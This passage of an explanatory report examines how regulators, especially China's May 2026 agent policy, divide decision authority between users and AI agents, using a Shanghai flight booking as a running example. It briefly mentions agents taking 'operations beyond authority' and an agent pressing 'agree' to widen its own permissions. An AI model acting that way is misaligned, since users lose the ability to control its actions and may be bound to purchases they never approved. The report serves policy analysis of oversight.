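# The user's right to know about and veto decisions made by AI agents: how regulators divide authority between user and agent

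## What does it mean to know about and veto an agent's decision?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a task and carries it out through tools such as apps, browsers and payment services. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text that its reader can ignore, an agent books flights, sends emails or deletes files on behalf of a person (the user) who may not be watching. Developers and regulators therefore have to settle which decisions an agent may take alone, which it must bring back to the user, and what the user can still do after the agent has acted. China addressed this in a May 2026 policy that sorts an agent's decisions into three classes and says that users keep the right to know and the final say.

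When a task takes eight or ten steps, it isn't obvious what "knowing" about a decision or having "the final say" means. A user may learn of a payment before it happens or from a bank statement a week later. Having the final say could mean being able to block the payment, or it could mean the very different power to get the money back afterwards.

### How an agent carries out a task

The user supplies a goal. The model drafts a plan, chooses a first step and issues a tool call, which is an instruction to other software, such as to search for flights, open a page or charge a card. The model reads the result the tool sends back, revises the plan if necessary and issues the next call. This loop continues until the task is complete, something blocks it or somebody stops it. OpenAI describes a visible version of this loop on its help pages for ChatGPT agent, an older product that works through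 a browser. The agent takes screenshots of the browser window, uses them to decide what to click or type, and changes course when it runs into an error.

This matters for consent because the user's instruction sets only the goal. The agent chooses its actions as results come in, so nobody, including the developer, can list them all beforehand.

By late 2026 several large firms offered such agents to consumers. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. In December the company opened Dots to a cheaper subscription tier. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a typical errand in which the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match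 policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve".

Meta's Muse, which launched in the United States in September and in Britain in November, can keep comparing products after the user closes the app. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, the user must still approve each purchase at checkout, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method. The Doubao phone assistant, from the Chinese company ByteDance, operates other apps through the phone's screen by tapping and typing as a person would. iFeng's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) says the consumer version was released on 14 September 2026, with the phone-operating function still in beta.

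### A trip to Shanghai

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a trip to Shanghai next week, budget 5,000 yuan." Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* ("An emerging permission system for agents' actions," 2026) traces the steps that follow a similar request, for a flight only. The user can undo some of those steps but not others. Whether ordering, paying and rebooking can be undone depends on the fare and the seller, so the answers for those steps are only typical.

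| Step | What it changes | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar | The agent now holds private information | No. The user can cut off further access, but the reading has happened |
| Confirms identity details | A booking site may receive a name and ID number | No, once the site has them. The user can only ask for deletion |
| Compares fares | Nothing outside the agent | Nothing to undo |
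| Picks a flight | The agent's own plan | Yes, freely, until the order goes in |
| Places the order | A booking now exists with a seller | Usually, before payment. Afterwards on the seller's terms |
| Pays | Money leaves the account | Only through a refund, which needs someone else's cooperation and may cost a fee |
| Writes the calendar entry | The user's own records | Yes, completely |
| Rebooks, if plans change | The first seat goes back on sale | Often not. The old seat or fare may have gone |

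How noticeable a step is has little to do with whether it can be reversed. Users readily notice a payment, but an agent can read their calendar without drawing attention, and that cannot be undone. GeekRadar similarly observes that, with Muse, a purchase is easier to recognise than permission to read an account.

Choosing the flight is unusual because it is free to undo but involves most of the user's preferences. A fare of 3,900 yuan is within budget even if the plane leaves at six in the morning from the wrong side of the city. If the agent doesn't stop until the payment page, the user sees a plausible total and has to work out what choice led to it. The word "trip" is also ambiguous. The user may have meant only the flight, or the flight and a hotel, and the 5,000 yuan may cover one or both. Huxiu raises the same problem for agents that hand work to other agents, asking whether one of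 them could treat permission to book a ticket as permission to buy a hotel room, car hire and insurance.

### Notice before, during and after

Advance notice is usually an approval request, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse one particular action. An agent can also display its plan without asking for approval. Either way, the notice is useful only if it includes the details the user needs to judge the action. GeekRadar gives the example of a shoe order with the right price but the wrong size, which a shopper who checks only the total will approve. For the Shanghai trip, useful advance notice would include the departure time, airport, refund terms and seller as well as the fare.

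Users also need to know what they have already permitted. An authorisation is permission given in advance for a kind of action, within stated limits, and some products set one up by default. Huxiu's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) compares three Chinese agents. A user who switches Alipay to its AI version, Abao, authorises it to call on every service in the app and to read bills, orders and utility payments. Payments and medical insurance still need separate confirmation, but the user must switch off the other permissions item by item in the settings. *阿宝、小微和豆包* predicts that most people will never open those settings, and so will have exposed their spending data without quite realising it. WeChat's agent, Xiaowei, has data access across different services switched off by default. With a default like Abao's, the agent reads the user's calendar and order history several steps before the user sees an accurate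 notice at the payment page.

Notice during a task means that the user can watch it live. Google has been testing multi-step tasks for its Gemini assistant on some phones since February 2026. The user can check progress while the task runs in the background, take over at any time, and give final confirmation before a purchase, according to 奇点湃 (2026), in *豆包把Agent手机从演示做成了日常*. Muse likewise lets users open a view of the browser session. A live view helps only users who are watching, though, and much of the appeal of these products is that users don't have to watch. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to monitor an internet bill, which might run for months.

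After the agent acts, the user can check the activity log, which records what the agent did, when, and under which authorisation. Fast Company Middle East describes Meta's version as an audit trail of what Muse has done and what it plans to do. A log doesn't prevent any action by itself, so the harder an action is to reverse, the earlier the user has to be notified. The user can read about the calendar entry later and delete it, but would have to ask for a refund of the payment. Once the agent has read the calendar, the user can only tighten the permission for next time.

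### Four different powers

People use "veto" for at least four user actions: refusing an approval request, interrupting a task, revoking an authorisation, or reversing a finished action. These actions happen at different moments, and a product can offer one without the others.

Refusing a proposed action is the simplest form of veto. The agent proposes a 4,800-yuan itinerary, the user says no, and no money is spent. But the user can refuse only when asked, and does not control when that happens. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but does "low-risk" tasks without approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse suggests an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Whoever writes Sentinel's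 rules therefore decides how often the user can refuse.

The user's own answers can also reduce the number of decisions they are asked to approve. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible replies to a request as deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions and, for some personal accounts, always allow. A user who chooses "always allow" to complete one booking also authorises many other actions.

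Muse users can interrupt a task in progress by stopping it, or by taking over the browser and finishing it themselves. Both are forms of override, the power to stop, change or replace what the agent has decided. The effect of a stop depends on when it happens. If the user stops the Shanghai booking while the agent is comparing fares, the agent has not ordered anything. A stop between the order and the payment leaves an unpaid reservation that may lapse or may need cancelling. A stop just after the payment only prevents the agent from adding the calendar entry.

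An interrupted agent keeps its permissions and might use them again later, unless the user revokes them. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* notes that Muse users choose which apps the agent can access and can later withdraw that access. Huxiu's essay on action permissions describes a more detailed authorisation that software can read. In its example, the agent may book and pay for a flight, spending under 5,000 yuan, but may not sign contracts. It may delegate the job down at most two further levels, and its authority ends on Friday or whenever the user withdraws it. A user who distrusts the agent's payments can then freeze only payment and let the fare search continue. The essay recommends this over a general off-switch, which it calls needlessly blunt in most cases.

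Reversal, or rollback, is the only power that applies to what the agent has already done, and the only one that regularly depends on outsiders. The developer can build a stop button and a permissions page on its own, but no button in Muse or Dots can force an airline to refund a ticket. A promise that the user has the final say is therefore easy to keep for a calendar entry but quite hard to keep for an airfare, unless the user decides before the agent pays.

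### How much the user has to do

Agents differ in how much they leave to the user, and consumer products usually describe this in loose terms such as "proactive", "always-on" and "in control". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more exactly, as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and separates it from capability. To illustrate the distinction, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request (a research question about the economic effects of generative AI) fixed and changes only the user's role. The same comparison works for the Shanghai trip.

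At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The user opens the travel site and runs the search, and the agent suggests dates or summarises the fare rules. The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion, so the user's main control is owning the whole workflow. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator* and shares the work with the agent. The user might pick the flights while the agent fills in the passenger forms. For this, the user needs a plan they can edit directly, a shared view of progress and a way to take over the agent's part at any time.

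At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives directions and preferences. The agent plans and books the trip, and asks along the way whether the user prefers mornings or a particular airport. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. The agent picks the flight itself and asks for confirmation. The user's controls are a list, set beforehand, of the actions that need approval, and the ability to reject a proposal and see alternatives. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch that ends all activity.

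The levels show clearly what control users lose as an agent's autonomy increases. Users can lose direct takeover at level 3, and they lose a say in the plan at level 4 and the ability to refuse at level 5. The levels fit actual products less neatly. A Muse user is an approver at checkout, close to an observer while Muse compares shoes, and a collaborator if they take over the browser. It seems more accurate to assign a level to each step than to the whole agent, and China's three classes likewise apply to decisions.

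It is hard to sort an agent's steps into those that need the user's approval and those that don't. At a Fudan University seminar on agents and the law, the lawyer Chi Cheng proposed leaving low-risk errands such as booking tickets to the agent, while the user would personally perform or separately confirm any disposal of assets or act involving identity (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*). The Shanghai trip fits both categories, because it is a ticket booking that includes an identity check and a payment. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also worry about approval fatigue, where users approve without reading.

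They do suggest a way to check an agent's actual level. A tester runs it first with no user available, then with a user who only approves or rejects, then with more and more help, until it reaches a set threshold of success. An agent that has to stop at the payment page would fail the Shanghai task in the first round and pass in the second, which makes it a level 4 agent regardless of how its developer advertises it. They would have an outside body use such evidence to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer who gave the agent new tools would have to renew the certificate.

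### Decisions about a person and decisions for a person

People affected by a software decision can be in very different positions. When a bank uses a model to turn down a loan applicant, the applicant did not choose the model, cannot instruct it, and wants something from the bank. An explanation would help, and so would a member of staff with the power to reconsider the decision. A traveller whose own agent picks a flight, by contrast, set the goal and can change it. The traveller needs notice in time to intervene, limits the agent cannot exceed, and a way to stop it.

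Most older rights suit people in the loan applicant's position. Data protection law covers automated decision-making, in which a decision about a person is made without meaningful human involvement, and it gives that person rights against the organisation that decides. Huxiu's short history of AI governance helps to explain why these rights fit agents less well. Chatbots first raised questions about harmful or false output. Systems that screened CVs and assisted with approvals and risk control then raised concerns about fairness to the people being assessed. Agents that delete files and place orders came last, and rules about fair judgement barely cover those actions.

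The older rights do not transfer well either. A right to human review after the event would have someone else review a choice that the traveller could have made in five seconds beforehand. Zhai Wei, a legal scholar at the same Fudan seminar, described today's agents as tools under the user's direction, whose actions express the user's will. Another participant proposed that what an agent declares to another party, on its user's instructions, should count as the user's own declaration, perhaps with exceptions for public safety and major personal or property interests. Under that rule, the airline could hold the user to the six o'clock flight. Nobody treats a bank's refusal as the applicant's own act, so the chance to say no beforehand matters much more to a person whose agent can commit them to a contract.

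One errand can involve both kinds of decision. While the agent is paying for the flight, the card issuer's fraud model may flag the charge as suspicious and block it. The user can overrule the agent's choice of flight but can only complain about the block. The distinction is less clear when an employer provides the agent and sets its rules, which makes the employer the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. If the agent then rejects a convenient flight because company policy forbids the fare, it has made a decision for the employee that is also partly about them.

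## What do China's rules require, and which of them are binding?

China's promise that users keep the final say over their agents comes from a policy document, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (the Opinions). By itself, the document gives users nothing they can enforce against a developer. The Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it jointly on 8 May 2026. China also has binding rules that apply to AI agents, but these protect narrower interests, mainly users' personal data and the safety of phones sold with an agent already installed.

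The Opinions promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. Of the 38 items, ten deal with safety and governance, nineteen describe settings where the government would like agents used, from greenhouses to courts, and the rest concern technology, standards and industry. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that phone assistants and cloud agents had spread quickly, and that their autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, loss of control and 越权操作, literally "operations beyond authority". The official also cited a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

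### The rule on decisions

Item 6 of the Opinions contains the rule on decision authority. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it first calls for clear boundaries and permissions for three kinds of decision:

- decisions "reserved exclusively for users" (reserved decisions)
- decisions that need the user's authorisation (authorised decisions)
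- decisions the agent makes by itself (autonomous decisions)

It then guarantees that users have the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions, that they have the final power over those decisions, and that the agent must stay within the scope they have authorised. These guarantees apply within the limits of law, social morality and ethics, so a user can't make an unlawful action acceptable by authorising it.

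The translations differ on what users have final authority over. The version in appsecadventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) gives users "final decision-making power" regarding the agent's autonomous *decisions*, while Geopolitechs' version gives them "ultimate decision-making authority" over its autonomous *actions*. This matters because a user can still change a decision until the agent acts on it, but an action may already be complete.

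Both phrases correspond to the Chinese 最终决策权 (*zuìzhōng juécè quán*). The last character, 权, can mean either a right or a power, and it also ends 知情权, the "right to know". English translators have to choose, and "right" may suggest a claim that a court would protect. The middle word, 决策 (decision-making), also appears in the Opinions' definition of an agent as a system that autonomously perceives, remembers, makes decisions, interacts and executes. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, reproduces that definition in Chinese and English. Making decisions is therefore part of what defines an agent, and the user holds the final power to decide.

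The user's right to know and final say both apply to decisions the agent makes autonomously. This is sensible because the user needs extra protection when the agent doesn't ask. The user already makes reserved decisions personally and gives permission for authorised ones.

### What the rule leaves open

Item 6 does not assign specific actions to its classes. In its commentary, Geopolitechs lists questions that a product team would want answered but that the Opinions leave open, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or submit government forms by itself. One developer could let an agent order flights autonomously while a competitor reserves that decision for the user, and both could claim to follow item 6.

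The rule also doesn't specify a form of notice. It leaves open whether users must learn of a decision before the agent acts, or whether an entry in the activity log afterwards is enough. Item 13 calls for "fair and reasonable" user agreements and privacy policies, but doesn't specify whether accepting one counts as knowing about a particular decision.

"Authorisation" is similarly ambiguous. The user might approve one order, all orders from one airline, or anything the agent considers necessary for a trip. Each is an authorisation in ordinary language, but with the broadest, the guarantee that the agent won't exceed its authorisation offers almost no protection. The text also doesn't specify whether the "user" is the employer or the employee when an employer supplies the agent and an employee gives it instructions.

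It isn't clear who should fill these gaps, because the verbs in item 6 ("clarify", "ensure") have no subject, as is common in Chinese policy documents. The closing part of the Opinions gives the three issuing bodies the job of refining supporting policies and adjusting them over time, so item 6 reads best as an instruction to write more detailed rules.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to write a detailed list of permitted actions, because it might soon have become outdated. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites the lawyer Wang Xinrui, who notes that AI products are changing rapidly and suggests that narrow "small-incision" laws can deal with typical risks. Until such a list exists, however, developers choose the classes themselves, and a promise about autonomous decisions does little to constrain a company that also decides how users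 learn of them.

### How can a decision be autonomous and still belong to the user?

Item 6 is consistent if the agent decides by default and the user can step in. Otherwise it seems to contradict itself, because an agent that may pick a flight without asking appears to own the choice, yet the user has the final power over it. Stepping in could mean interrupting the agent, reversing what it did, or changing which class the action belongs to, and these powers require very different things of a developer.

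The user can **interrupt** an autonomous decision, stopping or changing it before the agent finishes carrying it out. This fits the pairing with the right to know, since a user who learns of a decision in time can do something about it. An agent can choose and order a flight within seconds, so a stop button achieves little unless the agent shows its choice and waits before ordering. That pause resembles an approval request, except that the agent goes ahead if the user does nothing, while an unanswered approval request blocks the action.

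"Final" can also mean that the user can reverse a decision after it is made, as an appeal court can. Item 2 gives this reading modest support. It calls for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from (恢复) an agent's behaviour, but only when that behaviour is non-compliant, and a flight the user didn't want may comply with every rule. Read strictly, the reversal reading would greatly reduce the decisions an agent could make autonomously. A developer cannot *ensure* that the user can reverse a purchase if the airline refuses refunds, so an agent could not buy a non-refundable ticket autonomously.

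Under the **reclassifying** reading, the user can move a kind of action into another class, for example by telling the agent to ask before any order above 1,000 yuan. This fits the guarantee about the scope of authorisation and avoids the contradiction entirely, because the user sets the limits and the agent decides within them. However, it mostly helps with future decisions. A user who discovers that the agent has booked a six o'clock flight can require approval for later bookings but still has the ticket. The power must also be restricted, because if users could hand reserved decisions to the agent, nothing would separate those decisions from authorised ones.

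The readings lead to different results for the Shanghai trip. The table shows whether the agent could take each step without asking the user and still leave them the final say.

| Step | Final say means interrupting | Final say means reversing | Final say means reclassifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar | Only if it gives notice and waits first | No, the agent already has the information | Yes, if the user can set calendar access to "ask first" |
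| Confirms identity details | Only if it waits before sending them | No, the site already has them | Yes, if the user can require a request for each new site |
| Compares fares | Yes | Yes, there is nothing to undo | Yes |
| Picks a flight | Yes, until the order goes in | Yes, until the order goes in | Yes, if the user can ask to see a shortlist |
| Places the order | Only if it waits before submitting | Usually, while the booking is unpaid | Yes, if the user can require approval |
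| Pays | Only if it waits before charging | Only with a full refund | Yes, if the user can require approval |
| Writes the calendar entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebooks | Only if it waits before giving up the old seat | Often not | Yes, if the user can switch off changes |

The reclassifying reading is the most permissive, since every step could be autonomous as long as the settings page has a suitable switch. It would also give the least protection to users who never open their settings. The reversing reading is the strictest and would rule out autonomy for most of the steps that matter. The interrupting reading falls between them and depends on pauses that item 6 does not mention.

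The wording doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, but the most workable one probably combines interrupting and reclassifying, because a developer can build both without an airline's cooperation. Steps that the user can neither interrupt in practice nor undo, such as an instant payment, would then need authorisation. This would also help define the boundary between authorised and autonomous decisions, which the Opinions don't specify.

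### Guardrails, human review and tiers

Other parts of the Opinions relate to the user's control, though none creates a veto. Item 7 calls for technology such as embedded rules and behavioural guardrails to keep agents within the law in public, private and specialised settings. A guardrail is a limit that software enforces regardless of the model's output. For the Shanghai trip, a payment tool might reject any charge above 5,000 yuan. Such a limit would support the guarantee that agents stay within their authorisation, even when the user isn't watching.

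The same item proposes exploring blockchain and similar tools to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in important scenarios. This falls well short of a general duty to keep activity logs, because the item only proposes exploring these tools, and an ordinary flight booking may well not count as an important scenario.

Item 10 calls for regular risk identification, early warning and intervention, and for stronger review and interception by people and machines together. The human reviewer need not be the user. The item targets systemic risk, automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and online fraud, and a provider's own security staff would be the obvious people to look for those. They could even block a payment that the user wants. Item 10 therefore adds another party that can stop the agent, which may protect users but doesn't give them control of the agent.

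Item 11 sets up tiered governance. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant industry regulators decide where agents may operate, and they apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, the government relies on companies to test their own compliance, report information, follow platform rules and regulate themselves as an industry.

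These tiers don't match the three classes of decision, because item 11 sorts agents by field and possible impact, while item 6 sorts individual decisions by who takes them. A travel-booking agent seems to belong with low-risk daily services, but booking a trip includes an identity check and a payment, and finance probably belongs in the sensitive tier. If the whole booking stays in the lower tier, the company that builds the agent would also check whether its users actually have the final say.

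### The legal force of the Opinions

The document's name hints at its status, since "opinions" (意见) in Chinese administration normally set out policy and guide the work of officials. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls them "guidelines". Wang regards them as a supporting document for the State Council's 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, written for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies that need rules for pilots, testing and rollout.

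The contents of the Opinions also suggest that they are not binding. They include no penalties, no complaint procedure for users and no commencement date. A separate instrument, the interim measures on humanlike AI services, took effect on 15 July 2026 and covers products that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Some summaries mistakenly give that date as the one on which the Opinions became enforceable. The two are easy to confuse because item 5 of the Opinions also warns about humanlike techniques and emotional dependence.

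Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules may create administrative penalties. Item 6 is in a policy document, so a regulator could not penalize a developer for breaching that item alone. If an agent ordered a ticket without telling the user, the Cyberspace Administration could not fine its developer unless the developer had also broken some other law.

Secondary accounts tend to make the Opinions sound stricter than they are. The introduction in appsecadventures names finance, healthcare, government and the judiciary as high-risk sectors with stricter filing, testing and certification requirements. Item 11 names no sectors, and its examples are filing, testing and recalls. Certification appears in item 12, as a professional service that can help users choose an agent. The same introduction counts 33 application scenarios, but there are 19, the last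 of which is numbered 33. China Policy's summary says agents are "barred" from exploiting their data advantages, while the translations describe the authorities as working to prevent this. Geopolitechs sensibly predicts that office agents will need authorisation systems and logging, but the Opinions do not require them.

The Opinions still matter, because a state-owned company running a pilot has good reason to follow them whether or not a court would enforce them, and its suppliers then have to follow them too. The issuing bodies can also turn parts of them into binding rules. According to China Policy, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, including on important application scenarios. Wang expects policy documents and later laws together to settle common legal issues.

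For now, the instruments that apply to agents differ greatly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Organisations that handle personal data | Orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |
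| Implementation Opinions (May 2026) | Government bodies, as a work programme | No penalty from the Opinions alone |
| Device notice (November 2026) | Makers of devices sold with an agent installed | Trouble obtaining the licence that a device needs before it goes on sale |
| Agent interconnection standards | Device makers, as a reference for identity codes | Depends on how the ministry applies the device notice |
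| Behaviour-security standard T/SIA 065-2025 | Companies that choose to adopt it | Nothing, unless a contract or a binding rule refers to it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nobody, since it is guidance | No direct penalty |
| Industry pacts (July and November 2026) | Signatories | Mainly their reputation |

### What data protection law adds

The Personal Information Protection Law came into force in November 2021, well before consumer agents, but it gives users some enforceable rights. Under Article 24, an organisation that uses automated decision-making must make its decisions transparently and produce fair results, and it may not use them to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. If it uses automated decisions to send marketing, it must offer an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When an automated decision has a major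 impact on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

That right of refusal will rarely work as a veto over an agent. The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and then to decide. An agent that picks a flight from a traveller's past preferences arguably fits this definition, but the decision must also have a major impact, which is a harder condition to meet. An inconvenient departure time probably doesn't meet it, though a refused loan might. The pricing rule is likely to be more useful on the Shanghai trip. A travel site could violate Article 24 if it used personal data to work out that the traveller would pay more and raised the fare for that reason, whether a person or an agent did the search.

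Two less prominent articles come closer to the wording of item 6. Article 44 gives people the right to know about and decide on the handling of their personal information, and to restrict or refuse it, subject to exceptions in other laws. Article 15 lets people withdraw their consent to that handling and requires the organisation to provide a convenient way to do so. Withdrawal doesn't undo earlier handling that relied on the consent.

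Binding law is therefore strongest for the steps of the trip that involve data. A traveller who dislikes the agent reading their calendar can withdraw consent, and can complain to a regulator if the developer makes this difficult. The data law gives them no equivalent right if they dislike the flight, because that is a complaint about a purchase.

### Phones and other devices with an agent installed

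On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar telecoms equipment with preinstalled agents. 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes these agents as needing a licence to start work, although the device receives the licence.

A ministry notice also ranks low in China's legal system, but this one has more force than the Opinions because it builds on an existing licensing scheme. Telecoms regulations require a network access licence for equipment such as mobile phones, and manufacturers cannot sell unlicensed phones in China. The ministry can therefore add its requirements to a test that manufacturers already have to pass.

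每经网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) describes the main tests. A device must be checked against the relevant standards to ensure that the agent and hardware work together properly. It must also undergo a fraud-risk assessment and an advance evaluation of its ability to counter fraud. The manufacturer must keep the device consistent with the licensed version, report any major changes to the ministry, and put the changed device through testing as required.

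The notice also covers updates. According to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a manufacturer that sends updates to devices already in use must prepare an upgrade plan, and offer the update only after expert evaluation and consultation. Updates may matter more to the user's final say than the original test. A new phone's agent might stop at the order page, then place orders itself after an overnight update. Ordering would have moved from the authorised class to the autonomous one, though the user's settings look the same.

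According to a longer Shanghai Securities News account, republished in 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), companies also submit the plan to the ministry beforehand, with the timing, scale, target users and safeguards. The account presents this as a response to manufacturers that released new functions first and filed the paperwork later. Xinhua's summary is more restrained, so it is safer to rely on the evaluation and consultation than on every detail of the submission. None of these reports explains whether reducing approval requests would count as a major change. If it doesn't, an update could still weaken the user's control after passing review.

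The notice mentions user rights, which Xinhua lists among the areas where the ministry wants stronger management, along with permission calls, communications, network and data security, and task execution. 东方财富网 reports that developers must also publish a list of compatible devices on the agent's settings page, a duty the article connects to consumers' right to know and to choose. Users can learn from this list which devices the agent works on, but not what it decides for them, such as which flight it picked.

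The reported tests could still help indirectly. Xiang Ligang, the head of a consumer technology alliance, told Shanghai Securities News that reliability is the hardest problem for these agents because app screens vary so much and users' instructions are vague. An agent that misreads a screen may press "pay" instead of "back", and compatibility checks could catch some such errors before the phone goes on sale. Xiang wants independent security audits to become a mandatory national standard for agents.

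None of the tests in these accounts checks whether a user can refuse an order or stop a task in time, so an agent could presumably pass them all and still buy a ticket without asking. The device tests also cover only software installed on the phone, which excludes an agent that runs on a remote computer and is used through a browser.

### Identity codes, guidance and pacts

Under the notice, agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code, with reference to the national standards on agent interconnection. Those standards include the Agent Interconnection Protocol, a common method for agents to recognise and communicate with one another. The Opinions encourage companies to follow such standards and support mandatory ones in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but don't list interconnection. A voluntary standard can still gain force when a regulator mentions it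 in a licensing rule, as with the identity code, though 每经网's wording (参考, "refer to") leaves manufacturers some discretion.

An identity code helps after something has gone wrong. If two agents had access to the same airline account, the code could help show which one placed an order. It wouldn't show whether the user had authorised the order or stop the agent from placing it. The Supreme People's Court has addressed responsibility for agents' actions in a separate Opinion.

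The AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, is technical guidance first issued in 2024. The first two versions listed AI risks and recommended countermeasures but set no penalties for companies that took a different approach. Such guidance can influence later standards, but a user can't rely on it in a dispute with a developer.

Industry pacts followed in July and November 2026. The November pact, the 智能体发展自律公约 ("Self-discipline pact on the development of agents"), came out at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that 20 organisations launched it, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Its subjects include trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. These companies make many of the phones, apps and payment services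 that an agent would use, so their voluntary commitments could change more products than a stricter document they ignore, but users aren't party to the pact.

### A standard that does list actions

The China Software Industry Association's standard on the security of agents' behaviour, T/SIA 065-2025, contains the most detailed answer to the questions in item 6. The association issued it on 10 October 2025, seven months before item 6. The standard applies to agents on phones, computers and wearables that complete tasks together with other companies' apps.

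An agent that meets the standard must not carry out operations that affect the user's property or personal safety. An annex gives examples:

- making payments and transfers, or sending "red packets" (gifts of money)
- trading shares, funds or futures, and taking out loans
- closing an account or changing its password
- giving consent, granting authorisation or signing electronically
- permanently deleting data, for example through a factory reset
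- unlocking a home, safe or car

These are effectively reserved decisions, although they aren't called that. The entry on consent is particularly useful because an agent that could press "agree" on the user's behalf could widen its own permissions, which would leave the limits on authorised decisions with very little effect.

Another annex lists sensitive operations, including placing orders (without paying), booking travel, sending messages and emails, controlling household appliances, reading contacts or calendars, and learning preferences such as a favourite airline. When an agent does any of these by operating another app through the phone's system functions, it must display a reminder and let the user stop it at any time. A reminder requires less of the user than an approval request, since the agent can continue if the user doesn't respond. For these operations, the association in effect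 treats the user's veto as a right to interrupt the agent.

For the Shanghai trip, the agent would display a special reminder when it read the calendar and again when it placed the order, and then leave the payment to the user. It could rebook with a reminder, but the user would have to pay any extra charge. It could compare fares and pick a flight without a reminder, so the user would have to catch a bad choice at the order stage.

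The standard is also more specific than the Opinions about what users should know. Before a user switches on an agent, the agent must explain its abilities and limits, the range of its operations, the permissions it requests and how it will use personal data, and obtain the user's consent. It must ask again if a task requires new personal information, a wider range of operations or another system permission. It must keep a record of instructions and operations that the user can review. The user must be able to modify or end what the agent is doing, or take over manually. Each permission must be tied to both the device and the account, and the user must be able to view, change or revoke it in the settings without losing unrelated services.

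Some of these requirements can conflict. The agent must ask again whenever its task expands, but it must not notify users so often that it bothers them. The standard gives no number or test for "too often", so each developer has to decide. The association at least recognised that too many notices can be a problem, which item 6 does not address.

The standard's main limitation is that it is voluntary, so the "must" and "must not" in its clauses apply only to companies that choose to comply. Both annexes are informative, meaning they provide examples and leave the exact boundaries open. The drafting group consisted of universities, a research institute, smaller software companies and dozens of regional software associations. Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, which launched the November pact, are not listed as members.

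The standard's approach to payment may be too strict for current products. Alipay's agent, for instance, handles payments with the user's separate confirmation. This might comply if confirmation means the user is making the payment, but it might not if the agent is paying with the user's permission. The standard doesn't specify which interpretation applies. China's payment association has a separate convention on spending by agents.

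Under the standard, when an agent operates another company's app, that app also should not demand additional authorisation that interferes with the user's control. The ministry's November notice leans the other way, as it encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps at all.

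## Must the apps that an agent operates also agree?

Since November 2026, agents that come preinstalled on phones in China have needed consent from both the user and the developer of any app they operate. Chinese lawyers call this dual authorisation (双重授权). If a user tells an agent to order a car to the airport, for example, the agent may not operate the ride-hailing app unless the app's developer has agreed. The developer, which may well sell a competing agent, therefore has a veto that the user can't overrule. In the summer of 2026, an American court and the European Commission each dealt with related conflicts and sided, at least provisionally, with the company offering the AI product.

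### How apps blocked the first Doubao phone

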